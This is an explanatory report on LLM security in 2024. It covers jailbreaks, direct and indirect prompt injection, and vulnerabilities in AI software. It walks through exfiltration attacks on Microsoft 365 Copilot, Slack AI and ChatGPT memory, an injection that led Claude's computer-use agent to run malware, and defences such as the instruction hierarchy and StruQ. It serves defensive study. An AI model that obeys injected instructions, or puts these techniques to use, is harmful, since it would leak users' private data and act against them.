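# LLM security in 2024: the vulnerabilities found, the defences built, and the pace of discovery

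## What is an LLM vulnerability, and what was known at the start of 2024?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it first on a vast body of writing, then to answer questions and follow instructions. It can draft a letter or summarise a report and, once other software connects it to a mailbox or a web browser, act on someone's behalf. LLM security concerns how people can make an LLM, or a product built on one, serve purposes that its developer or users did not intend, and how to stop them. Most of the field's vocabulary dates from 2022 and 2023, and researchers still use some of the central terms in conflicting senses.

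### How an application builds its input

An email assistant built on an LLM might read a person's mail, summarise it and send messages on request. Suppose the user asks for a summary of this morning's mail. The model cannot access the mailbox directly, so the application's code assembles an input for it. The input begins with the system prompt, in which the application's developer sets the model's task and rules, including which tools it may call and what it must not do. The code then adds the user's message, fetches the morning's emails and adds their text. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. It computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The application displays the output if it is a summary, and sends a message if the output is a request to do so in an agreed format. An LLM that can take actions through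 tools in this way is called an agent.

Chatbots that answer from a collection of documents work in much the same way. The code searches for passages that resemble the question and joins them to it. In June 2024 the programmer Simon Willison, who has written about this problem since 2022, described a case where this went wrong without an attack. Someone had built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for Willison's software and asked it about the meaning of life, and it answered as a witty gerbil. The documentation included a sample command that told a model to play a witty gerbil. The search always returns its closest matches, however poor they are, and it had added that passage to the input.

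The gerbil appeared because nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, regardless of who wrote that text, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Websites pasted a visitor's entry straight into a command in SQL, the language of database queries, so a visitor could type an entry that worked as a command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the entry to the database separately, so the database never runs the entry as a command. Willison, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), hoped for an equivalent for LLMs, with one slot for instructions and others for data. One variant of GPT-3, OpenAI's then-current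 model, already had two such slots, and instructions placed in the data slot still took effect. By April 2023 he thought the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the models of the time. Developers can mark which part of the input is data and train a model to give that part less weight. David C describes such measures as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and concludes that developers may never be able to remove the weakness completely.

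### Model, application and software stack

Flaws in the email assistant can lie in the model, in the application built on it, or in the software stack that runs both.

The model layer is the trained LLM itself, regardless of the product that uses it. Its typical weakness is the jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user could jailbreak the assistant's model by coaxing it into explaining how to commit a crime, without involving the mailbox.

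The application layer is what the assistant's developer adds, including the system prompt, the code that fetches mail, and the tools and their permissions. Prompt injection, which belongs to this layer, is text that makes a model depart from the instructions of the application's developer or user. In direct prompt injection the user types this text, and in indirect prompt injection someone else plants it in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page, an email or a document. For example, a stranger can send the user an email containing a sentence that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. When the user asks for a summary, the model continues the text as though the user had made the stranger's request, and the application carries it out because it has permission to search and send mail.

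Injection is a vulnerability of the application, even though the missing boundary is a property of the model. As Willison pointed out in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and the harm depends on what that application can do. In a translation program without tools, an injection just produces a silly translation. David C suggests thinking of the LLM as a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges can induce to act for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this account an LLM always remains open to such manipulation, so application designers have to plan for it. This is more urgent for agents, because every tool adds to what a successful injection can do.

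The software stack is the ordinary software around a model: serving software, libraries, connectors, interfaces and model files. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of model file formats that can carry program code, which runs when the serving software loads the file. An attacker who supplies such a file can take control of the machine without writing a prompt. Converting the model to a safe format removes the risk.

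Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in practice. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection can cause a jailbreak, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat injection detectors that are language models. Definitions also vary. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early literature, defines prompt injection as extracting or manipulating the system prompt. That definition does not clearly cover an email that diverts an assistant without doing either, though the survey discusses indirect attacks under the same heading.

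### Who attacks and who is harmed

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The victim is often the company, which is embarrassed by a screenshot. More seriously, the model could give someone real help with a crime that harms a third person, though Willison wrote in March 2024 that he had not heard of a real case of this. In a direct injection, the attacker is again the user, and the victim is the business whose application is diverted from its task. In an indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider who may never have used the product, and the victim is a user who only asked for something as ordinary as a summary.

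Jailbreaks and prompt injection therefore need different defences. A filter trained on known jailbreaks learns to recognise requests for dangerous things. It may miss an injected instruction to forward the sales figures, because the user could make the same request and the instruction is wrong only because a stranger wrote it. Willison warned buyers about products sold as protection against injection but trained on jailbreaks. He also thought that confusing the terms led people who dislike censored models to dismiss injection as a censorship issue, even though people who want a model that never refuses still don't want it to mail out their password resets.

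### Why the machinery for software flaws fits badly

Ordinary software has a settled routine for handling flaws. A researcher who finds one in, say, the assistant's mail connector reports it privately to the maker, and both keep quiet while the maker writes a patch. The flaw also gets a number on the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to MITRE, an authorised body called a CVE Numbering Authority assigns the number and adds a description and references, and the programme then publishes the record. The number serves only as a shared name for the flaw, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that neither MITRE nor the numbering authorities help to repair anything. OpenAI (2025), itself a numbering authority, often reserves a number once it has confirmed a flaw and begun work on it, and publishes the number only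 at disclosure.

Many records also include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which takes into account how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage follows. For example, Strix's *2024 CVE Vulnerabilities*, a commercial listing, lists scores for flaws in BentoML, a program for serving models. A flaw in how BentoML unpacks incoming data scores 9.8, "critical", and one that lets an attacker take the service down scores 7.5, "high".

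This routine works for flaws in the software stack, but weaknesses in a model's behaviour do not fit it well. The CVE programme, as quoted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), defines a vulnerability as a weakness whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbroken model that writes something vile has harmed none of those. MITRE also asks applicants for a product, a version and a type of problem, which is a poor fit for behaviour that is probabilistic. Applications usually let the model choose its tokens partly at random, so the same malicious email may succeed once and fail the next time. There is no faulty line of code to fix, because the same billions of numbers produce both good and bad answers. Retraining can make one attack fail more often, but it affects the whole model, and an attacker can reword the attack in endless ways. Severity is also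 hard to score, because the same weakness is trivial in the translation program and grave in the email assistant.

NVIDIA argues that models should almost never receive CVE numbers. It would assign one only if a model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and if the number would help users of that particular model rather than repeat a weakness all models share. The likely exception is a model that someone has deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, because people can identify and remove those specific weights. This argument is persuasive for jailbreaks but weaker for prompt injection. NVIDIA advises numbering the application instead, but OpenAI, which excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy, also generally reserves no numbers for flaws on its own servers. An exploitable flaw in a hosted assistant can therefore appear and be fixed without ever receiving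 a CVE number.

Others would rather change the list or add to it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes the broader word "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, and *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities. The CVE programme itself was still undecided. Minutes that MITRE published in January 2025 report that a survey on AI-related vulnerabilities had "surprisingly mixed results", and a working group was still defining "model" and "system". In other minutes, the CVE Board discussed a draft numbering guide that covered prompt injection. The group that drafted it held that most problems arise in applications of models.

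### Two rates

Since the behaviour is probabilistic, researchers describe it with rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If testers give the email assistant 20 tasks, try ten malicious emails against each, and data leaks in 30 of the 200 attempts, the rate by attempts is 15%. If those 30 leaks fall on 12 different tasks, the rate by tasks is 12/20, or 60%. Both figures are correct, but seeing only one can mislead a reader about the assistant.

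A filter also has a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly blocks. If a filter cuts the leaks to 4 in 200 attempts, or 2%, but also blocks 0.5% of ordinary emails, an office that receives 10,000 ordinary emails a day would lose 50 of them. If only one attack arrives that day, nearly all the emails the filter blocks are harmless.

A 2% success rate is also enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the probability that at least one of a hundred emails would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording will often resist close copies, which lowers the attacker's odds, while an attacker who learns from failures raises them. Still, small failure rates add up over many attempts, which is why Willison insisted in November 2023 that a fix that works 99%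 of the time is not good enough in security.

### The position at the end of 2023

Researchers knew long before chatbots that small changes to an input can make a trained model fail. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues made a classifier name the wrong object by altering images too slightly for people to notice, and later work applied the idea to text. By 2022 developers had begun to program applications in a new way, by writing instructions in English and pasting other people's text after them.

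Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* says the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked publicly whether services built on GPT-3 might suffer something like SQL injection, and Willison credits that post with coining "prompt injection". Willison came up with the same name four months later in response to examples from Riley Goodside, and his article popularised it. That same week a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that replied to mentions of remote work, and users quickly got it to recite its instructions and make threats. Willison wrote that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, and that no number of automated tests could rule out some unforeseen phrasing getting through.

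Those were direct injections. In early 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection, chiefly on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which read web pages for its users. At the time, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. In mid-2023 Zou and colleagues showed that a program could search for jailbreaks automatically, and that those it found on openly available models often worked on commercial ones too. When OpenAI let GPT-4 accept pictures that autumn, instructions written inside a picture also worked, and the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that such a picture could be used to send a private conversation to an outside server.

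The scientific record was thin. In a survey published in August 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues counted how many of the papers they discussed had passed peer review. The count was 27 of 36 for papers on the threats LLMs pose, such as fraud and malware, 20 of 42 for papers on prevention, and 3 of 15 for papers on vulnerabilities. They had chosen the papers from their own knowledge of the field, so the shares describe only their selection, but the order is what one would expect of such recent work.

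Model makers had started to claim progress by then. Anthropic presented Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, as more resistant to prompt injection. Willison believed the claim but thought the improvement was too small to change the risk much. He wanted a lab to prove that nobody could get around its defence, and none had. In December he advised developers to assume that anyone who could get text into their system could also trigger any action available to the model, and to minimise what a successful attack could reach.

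## What kinds of vulnerability were found in 2024?

Most of the vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed in 2024 were known weaknesses that did more damage as models gained access to more data and tools. Assistants could now read workplace messages and documents, ChatGPT began to remember information between conversations, and by October a model could operate a desktop computer. The new kinds of vulnerability were jailbreaks that depend on very long inputs and prompt injections that persist beyond the conversation in which they arrive. In the software stack, researchers mainly found mistakes that have been common in web programming for decades.

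### Long inputs, long conversations and repeated tries

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about as much as a long essay, and a year later the largest held several novels. LLMs pick up patterns from their input without retraining, so a user can show a model ten completed invoices and have it complete the eleventh. In April 2024 Anthropic disclosed that this ability can work against safety training, because a pattern repeated throughout a very long input can outweigh what the model learned about refusing. Attackers could not exploit this weakness while windows were short. Removing it by shortening the window would take away a feature customers pay for.

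Longer context windows also create more opportunities for prompt injection. An assistant that can read three hundred emails at once is more useful than one that can read three, but each additional email could contain an attacker's instructions.

A related weakness is that a model may refuse a request made all at once but gradually produce the same content over several innocent-looking turns. SC Media's review of the year (2024) described these multi-step jailbreaks as popular and attributed them to the models' limited "attention span". Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that one of them succeeded 65% of the time within three turns. This was a variant of the gradual coaxing people had used on chatbots since 2022, but researchers now measured how often it worked.

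Attackers can exploit the randomness in how a model picks its tokens by trying repeatedly. Researchers working with Anthropic reported in December 2024 that the share of harmful requests that got through kept rising, along a fairly regular curve, as the number of attempts grew. This confirmed on real models what arithmetic suggests, that even a small chance of failure per attempt adds up over many attempts.

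Pillar Security's 2024 jailbreak figures, which SC Media also cited, deserve caution because the company sells protection for AI applications. It reported that the average jailbreak took less than a minute and fewer than five exchanges, and that 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data. The 90% figure depends heavily on what Pillar counted as sensitive and which applications it monitored. SC Media judged that the most real harm so far had come from deepfake fraud and machine-written phishing emails, neither of which requires a vulnerability in a product.

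### Injection in four products

Disclosures about products are more informative than jailbreak statistics because they show what an attacker would have gained. Four disclosures from 2024 have a detailed public record, and researchers carried out the demonstrations in all four.

**Microsoft 365 Copilot** answers questions from a company's email and documents. In January 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft that Copilot could write text in characters its own interface did not display. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger replied that the flaw would be more serious as part of a longer chain of attack, and he sent Microsoft such a chain in February. He describes it in *Microsoft Copilot*, on his blog Embrace The Red. Text in a malicious email or shared document made Copilot search for other emails without asking the user and put their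 contents, invisibly, in a link. If the user clicked the link, the contents were sent to an outside server. In his demonstrations, Rehberger extracted sales figures and one-time login codes for Slack.

Rehberger was surprised that Copilot searched automatically, but not that it followed the injected text. An injection could otherwise leak only what was already in the conversation, but automatic search lets the attacker bring in anything the user can open.

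Microsoft opened a case on the Copilot flaw in February and in April asked for time until the end of May. In mid-May it was still working on a comprehensive fix. By 2 July the demonstration no longer worked, apparently because Copilot had stopped displaying links, but the injection was still possible. Microsoft did not answer Rehberger's question about what it had changed. He presented the flaw publicly on 24 August.

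**Slack AI**, a feature that answers questions from a company's Slack messages, had a similar problem. PromptArmor, a company that assesses the AI in other firms' software, reported it on 14 August 2024 and explained it in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. Any member of a Slack workspace can read its public channels, and Slack AI drew on public channels that the person asking had never joined. An attacker with an account could therefore leave a message in a public channel that had no other members. If a colleague then asked Slack AI for an API key (a secret that lets one program use another) that they had stored in a private channel, the search would return both the key and the attacker's message. The answer would contain a link that sent the key to the attacker if the colleague clicked it.

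The victim would have had trouble tracing the attack, because in PromptArmor's demonstration the answer cited only the private channel and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, which produced a phishing link, the answer did cite the attacker's channel, so the citations did not consistently identify the source of the attack.

Slack asked for more information and then, on 19 August, replied that the evidence was insufficient. It explained that messages in public channels are open to every member, as intended. This did not address PromptArmor's point that the attacker's message could steer an answer containing someone else's private data. The report became public on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. The next day, Slack (2024) said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data and described the circumstances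 as "very limited and specific".

The attack required an account in the same workspace and a click from the victim, which partly supported Slack's position. But a large company has thousands of accounts, and one dishonest employee or stolen password would have been enough to give an attacker access. The account requirement may also have disappeared after 14 August, when Slack AI began to read uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. PromptArmor had tested before that change, but thought it highly likely that a malicious document would work just as well once an employee had uploaded it.

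**ChatGPT's memory** allowed an attack to persist across conversations. OpenAI introduced the feature in February 2024 and extended it to free and most paying users in September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The model can save notes about the user, which the application adds to later conversations. Rehberger found that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save a note of the attacker's choosing. When he reported this in May 2024, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

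In June he followed up with a demonstration in which the planted note was an instruction to send out everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied, in that conversation and all later ones. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the attack used an old method, sending the data out through image addresses. To display an image, an app requests it from the server named in the image's address, and the address can carry data. The user does not have to click anything, and the image can be invisible.

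Rehberger had reported that route to OpenAI in April 2023. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check on addresses, but it ran on the user's side and only the web version had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps had the same gap in 2024. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247, about seventeen months after the first report. Rehberger noted that the check still let a little information through, and that a web page could still plant false memories. He advised users to review their stored memories regularly.

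**Claude's computer use**, which Anthropic released as a public beta in October 2024, let the model operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* warned that screenshots from the internet could contain prompt injections. It also reported that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model and 70–75% for people.

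Rehberger confirmed the warning within days. In *ZombAIs*, published on Embrace The Red, he reports that a web page he wrote led the agent to download and run malware, which gave him remote control of the machine. The model's training blocked some of his attempts before one succeeded. He called the weakness a fundamental design problem of such agents and credited Anthropic with being open about it.

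Anthropic had no single flaw to patch, and there was no fix date. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted that month, Anthropic said it had trained the new models to resist injections. It still advised developers to run the agent on a separate virtual machine, restrict its access to data and websites, and have a person confirm sensitive steps. According to Anthropic's *Computer use*, the company later added classifiers that look for possible injections in screenshots, but text on a web page may still override the user's instructions.

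### What the four cases share

Each product combined private data, text from strangers and a way to send something out.

| Product | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email and documents the user can open | An email or shared document | A link containing hidden text | Apparently stopped displaying links, by July 2024 |
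| Slack AI | Messages in private channels | A message in a public channel | A link in the answer | Patch on 20 August 2024, details unpublished |
| ChatGPT for macOS | Current and later conversations | A web page or document | An image from an outside server | Closed the image route in September 2024 |
| Claude computer use | Whatever is on the machine | A web page | The machine's internet connection | Warnings at launch, classifiers later |

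Stealing data through prompt injection requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison later called this combination the "lethal trifecta", and system-level defences start from the same observation. In the cases where the fix is known, ChatGPT and apparently Copilot, the vendor blocked the route for sending data out but left the injection in place. That was reasonable, because nobody knew how to stop the injection itself, but any new feature that could send data out would make theft possible again, as OpenAI's macOS app did. Blocking these routes is not enough to protect an agent that operates a computer, because an injection could also make it run malware, which is harmful even on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

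Three of the four vendors initially rejected a report that later led to a fix. Microsoft judged hidden characters trivial, OpenAI classed a false memory as a problem of model behaviour, and Slack reasoned that anyone was allowed to read a public message. Two of these reports each described a single component, and the serious harm appeared only when Rehberger combined it with others. Four cases are weak evidence of how vendors usually respond, especially since one persistent researcher supplied three of them, and reports that vendors accept and fix quietly may never become public. But they suggest that staff who assess reports one component at a time will underrate this kind of flaw.

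*Trust No AI* (December 2024) collects Rehberger's findings and sorts prompt injections by the three traditional aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The thefts above breach confidentiality. Earlier in 2024, Rehberger had shown that a Word document could breach integrity by making Copilot pose as a support agent and try to scam its user. He had also shown that a planted memory could breach availability by stopping ChatGPT from answering in later conversations. Injections therefore fit the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability much better than jailbreaks do.

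Researchers also showed that injections could spread. In their experimental worm, Morris II, a malicious email entered an assistant's document store and caused the assistant to write more emails containing the same text and private information. The experiment used only the elements in the table.

### The software around the model

The most systematic count of 2024's flaws concerns ordinary software. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 LLM projects. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects with more than 1,000 stars, more than 30 logged issues and an update within the past year, then manually checked the 619 candidates and kept 567. They gathered 4,157 records from the CVE list, GitHub's own advisory database, the bug-bounty site huntr and four security companies. After they removed duplicates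 and records from other years or irrelevant projects, 597 remained.

Two of the researchers labelled these by hand. In a pilot, their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after they clarified the guidelines, and was above 0.8 for the full set. They dropped 68 records that were irrelevant or contained too little information, which left the 529.

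The study divides the flaws into data, model and application layers, but nearly all of them belong to what this report calls the software stack. Its "model layer" covers flaws in the programs that train, monitor and serve models, not jailbreaks. The application layer had 266 flaws (50.3%), the model layer 226 (42.7%) and the data layer 37 (7.0%). By type of software, front ends and applications, the parts a user sees and types into, had the most, with 210 (39.7%). Tools for logging and managing models in operation came next with 124, followed by training frameworks with 67 and the orchestration frameworks that chain model calls together with 33. Software for serving models had only 21.

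These shares partly reflect where people looked for flaws. Of the 597 records, 397 came from huntr, which pays people to find flaws in AI software, so the projects that interested its hunters have a large effect on the shares. Four projects (AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle) account for 178 of the 529 flaws, or a third. PaddlePaddle's 41 probably make up most of the count for training frameworks. The study's table of sources also contains an error, since its deductions for GitHub's database leave no records, yet the table lists 92 from that database. The broad finding that flaws cluster where software meets outside input still holds, but the percentages don't measure the relative danger of each kind of software.

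The root causes show how little of this was peculiar to AI:

- **Poor control of files, connections and other resources** caused 242 flaws (45.7%). In 130 of them, about a quarter of the whole set, the program accepted a file path from outside without checking that it stayed in the intended folder, so an attacker could read or overwrite other files.
- **Failure to neutralise untrusted text** caused 133 (25.1%). This group includes the classic injections into databases, web pages and system commands.
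- **Faulty access control** caused 65 (12.3%). In Lunary, people whom an organisation had removed could go on editing its prompt templates with their old credentials.
- **Errors in calculation or in handling exceptions** caused 14 (2.6%), and the remaining 75 had scattered causes.

Only 28 flaws, about 5%, carry the label for software that uses a model's output without checking it, but they are especially interesting because they connect prompt injection to the rest of computer security. LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM applications, had a component that ran database queries written by a model, so anyone who could influence the model could read or delete the data. Programmers learned long ago to keep users' text out of database commands, but here it could get in through the model. LlamaIndex, a similar framework, ran program code written by a model, which could let an attacker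 take over the server. Lollms-WebUI displayed model output as live web content, so an injected script could run in the user's browser.

Wang and colleagues found available fixes for 300 of the 529 flaws (56.7%). Some of the other 229 were recent when they collected the data, so the share without a fix would have fallen later. Of the 300 fixes, 24 (8%) did not work, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. The most common reason was a faulty path check. MLflow, for example, tried to fix a flaw that let attackers delete files outside the permitted folder, but the new check misread certain specially encoded paths. LlamaIndex blocked a pattern that was common in dangerous generated code, but someone then found a way to attack without using that pattern. The 8% is a minimum, since it includes only the failures that somebody noticed and reported.

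Some of the worst exposure came from software that worked as its makers intended. Wang and colleagues observe that many frameworks assume a safe local network, but many users put them on the open internet without access controls. Their example is ShadowRay, a campaign against Ray, a framework that distributes AI work, including model serving, across machines. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers for months to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed that there was a vulnerability, since its documentation told users to run Ray only inside a trusted network. Because of the dispute, many scanning tools did not flag the problem.

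Attackers could also put program code in model files saved with pickle, a format many Python programs use. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. Loading one of them opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. JFrog said the uploader might have been a researcher, but the code worked. Hugging Face already scanned for such files and marked suspicious ones as unsafe, but users could still download them.

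Similar flaws turned up in the model-loading code of well-known libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers. Wang and colleagues explain why automated tools have trouble finding these flaws. The tools trace untrusted data from its point of entry, which in a web application is usually a form or a request. Here the untrusted data is the model, which can come from many places the tools do not recognise as entry points.

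### What researchers still report in 2025 and 2026

Indirect prompt injection that leads to data theft is still the most regularly reported class of vulnerability. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) records that Rehberger and others planted lasting false memories in Google's Gemini, much as Rehberger had done with ChatGPT. In January 2026 Willison described a case close to the textbook example of an email assistant. A single untrusted email made Superhuman AI send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's form. Superhuman had restricted where images could come from, but it allowed a Google address that also hosts forms, which store the data sent to them. The company treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

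Microsoft's Copilot products have had several more vulnerabilities. Windows Central's *A critical Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* reports that the security company Varonis found SearchLeak, a three-stage attack chain that could silently extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis later found CoSnitch in the personal version of Copilot, which the United Nations University describes as the company's third major finding of 2026. One harmless-looking link was enough to start any of the three attacks. Microsoft has fixed CoSnitch, and neither Microsoft nor Varonis saw evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix.

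Agents that write code or browse the web are more powerful tools with the same weakness. In November 2025 Google listed both data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its programming environment, so it would not pay bounties for reports of them. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a demonstration in which a documentation page made a coding assistant send code and cloud credentials to a service that Antigravity's default settings allowed. It also reports that an update to Amazon's Q coding extension in July 2025 contained an instruction to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

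The other classes of vulnerability persist as well. Researchers continued to publish multi-turn jailbreaks in 2025. That February, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that its scanner had not flagged. In November, Oligo reported that attackers were again targeting exposed Ray servers through the flaw that Anyscale had disputed two years earlier.

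## How were models trained to resist attacks?

Where the fix is known, the vendors in those product cases blocked the way out without changing the model. Researchers spent 2024 trying to change the model itself so that it would not follow a stranger's instructions or answer dangerous requests. They used fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy and the University of California, Berkeley's StruQ and SecAlign address prompt injection, while circuit breakers address jailbreaks.

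### Ranking the sources of instructions

Chat models receive their input in labelled parts, with special tokens that mark where each message begins and who it comes from. In early 2024, however, these labels had little effect on which part a model followed when two conflicted. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) attributes prompt injection, system prompt extraction and jailbreaks to this weakness. It compares an LLM to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

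In "The Instruction Hierarchy", which OpenAI published in April 2024, Wallace and colleagues rank instructions by their source. The system message comes first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and finally the outputs of tools, which include web pages and emails. A model that obeyed only the system message would ignore the user's requests, so it should also follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher ones, which Wallace and colleagues call aligned. If the system message sets up a car salesman bot, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, but a request to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned. A question about fluid dynamics is also misaligned because it is unrelated to the bot's job, even though it doesn't contradict the system message. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can still do its task, and otherwise refuse.

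To make aligned examples, the researchers used a method they call context synthesis. They had an LLM write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each into smaller instructions (write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines). They placed these at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

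For misaligned examples, the researchers used context ignorance, which trains the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If an inbox contains a stranger's request for the sales figures, the target is the summary the model would write without that request. Tasks such as translation needed an extra step, because the model has to process all of the text, including any instructions in it. The researchers added a system message telling the model to treat such instructions as part of the text, then collected its answers. They used GPT-4 to discard the answers in which the injection had worked anyway, and trained the model on the rest without the added message, so that it learned to behave as if the message were there.

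To defend against indirect injection, one team trained a second LLM by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the instructions it planted in search results confused the target model. They treated every instruction in a web page as misaligned. To test whether the resistance generalised, they left three kinds of attack out of the training data: jailbreaks, injections through tools other than the browser, and attempts to extract passwords from the system prompt.

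Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the hierarchy examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned without them. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, the largest gain. Gains on attacks left out of training reached 34%, and resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%. The two versions scored about the same on general tests of knowledge and language. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without any training, worked much less well.

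The training also led to some over-refusal, in which a model turns down requests it should have met. On most tests, the trained model followed harmless lower-ranked instructions almost as often as the comparison model, but it did worse on two. One test used innocent questions about the system prompt, such as whether the assistant has a browser, and the other used harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had built both tests around cases where the method was likely to cause over-refusal, and they expected no noticeable loss in ordinary use.

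The gains are harder to interpret than the losses. The test attacks came from public collections, from examples the researchers wrote by hand, and from the same kind of attacking model that had supplied the training data. None was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Wallace and colleagues thought the model was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. Their rule for web pages also doesn't suit every task. Someone who asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email wants it to follow instructions from a tool's output, and the researchers left such cases to later work.

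OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, a small model it released later in 2024. The Berkeley researchers tested that model with one type of hand-written injection, which succeeded 1% of the time. They could not run automated searches for better attacks because OpenAI offers the model only as a service. *When Context Gets Root* (August 2026) says that model providers now deliberately train models this way, so an application that mislabels a message creates a security problem.

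*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to follow a hierarchy of five levels, where earlier published methods had used three or four. It penalises more serious violations more heavily. The paper credits OpenAI's hierarchy as the first training-based response to prompt injection, although StruQ had appeared two months earlier.

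### A separate channel for data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) wanted LLMs to have separate slots for instructions and data, as Willison had hoped for in 2022. *StruQ*, their paper, explains the idea by comparison with early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a tone on the same line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, so people could fake the signal and make free calls. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

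StruQ, short for structured queries, has two parts. The first is an ordinary program, the front end, which takes the instruction and the data, such as an email, separately and joins them with reserved tokens. To keep these tokens from appearing anywhere else, the front end deletes any text in the data that would turn into one, though text that only resembles a token can remain. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one token can join the text around it into another.

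The second part is a model that has learned what the markers mean. The researchers started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and a public set of instructions with model answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they added text that imitates a finished answer and the start of a new task, a known trick for getting a model to treat its first task as finished. The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction. They also left examples without data unchanged, since these have no place for an injection.

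None of the added instructions was malicious. The model had to learn that an instruction in the data channel doesn't count, however innocent it is, so the researchers could build the training set by joining pieces of existing text. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y_w$, the training minimised the standard loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x),$$

which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

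The researchers tested StruQ on two open models, Llama and Mistral, with about seven billion parameters each. They took 208 tasks that included data and ended the data with an instruction to print a particular word, because injections work best at the end. Hand-written attacks succeeded in up to 96% of cases on the undefended models and at most 2% after training. The researchers also attacked their own front end with markers that nearly matched the real ones, and these attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of an older reference model. It preferred Llama's answers 67.2% of the time before training and 67.6% after. For Mistral, the rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%, a borderline difference.

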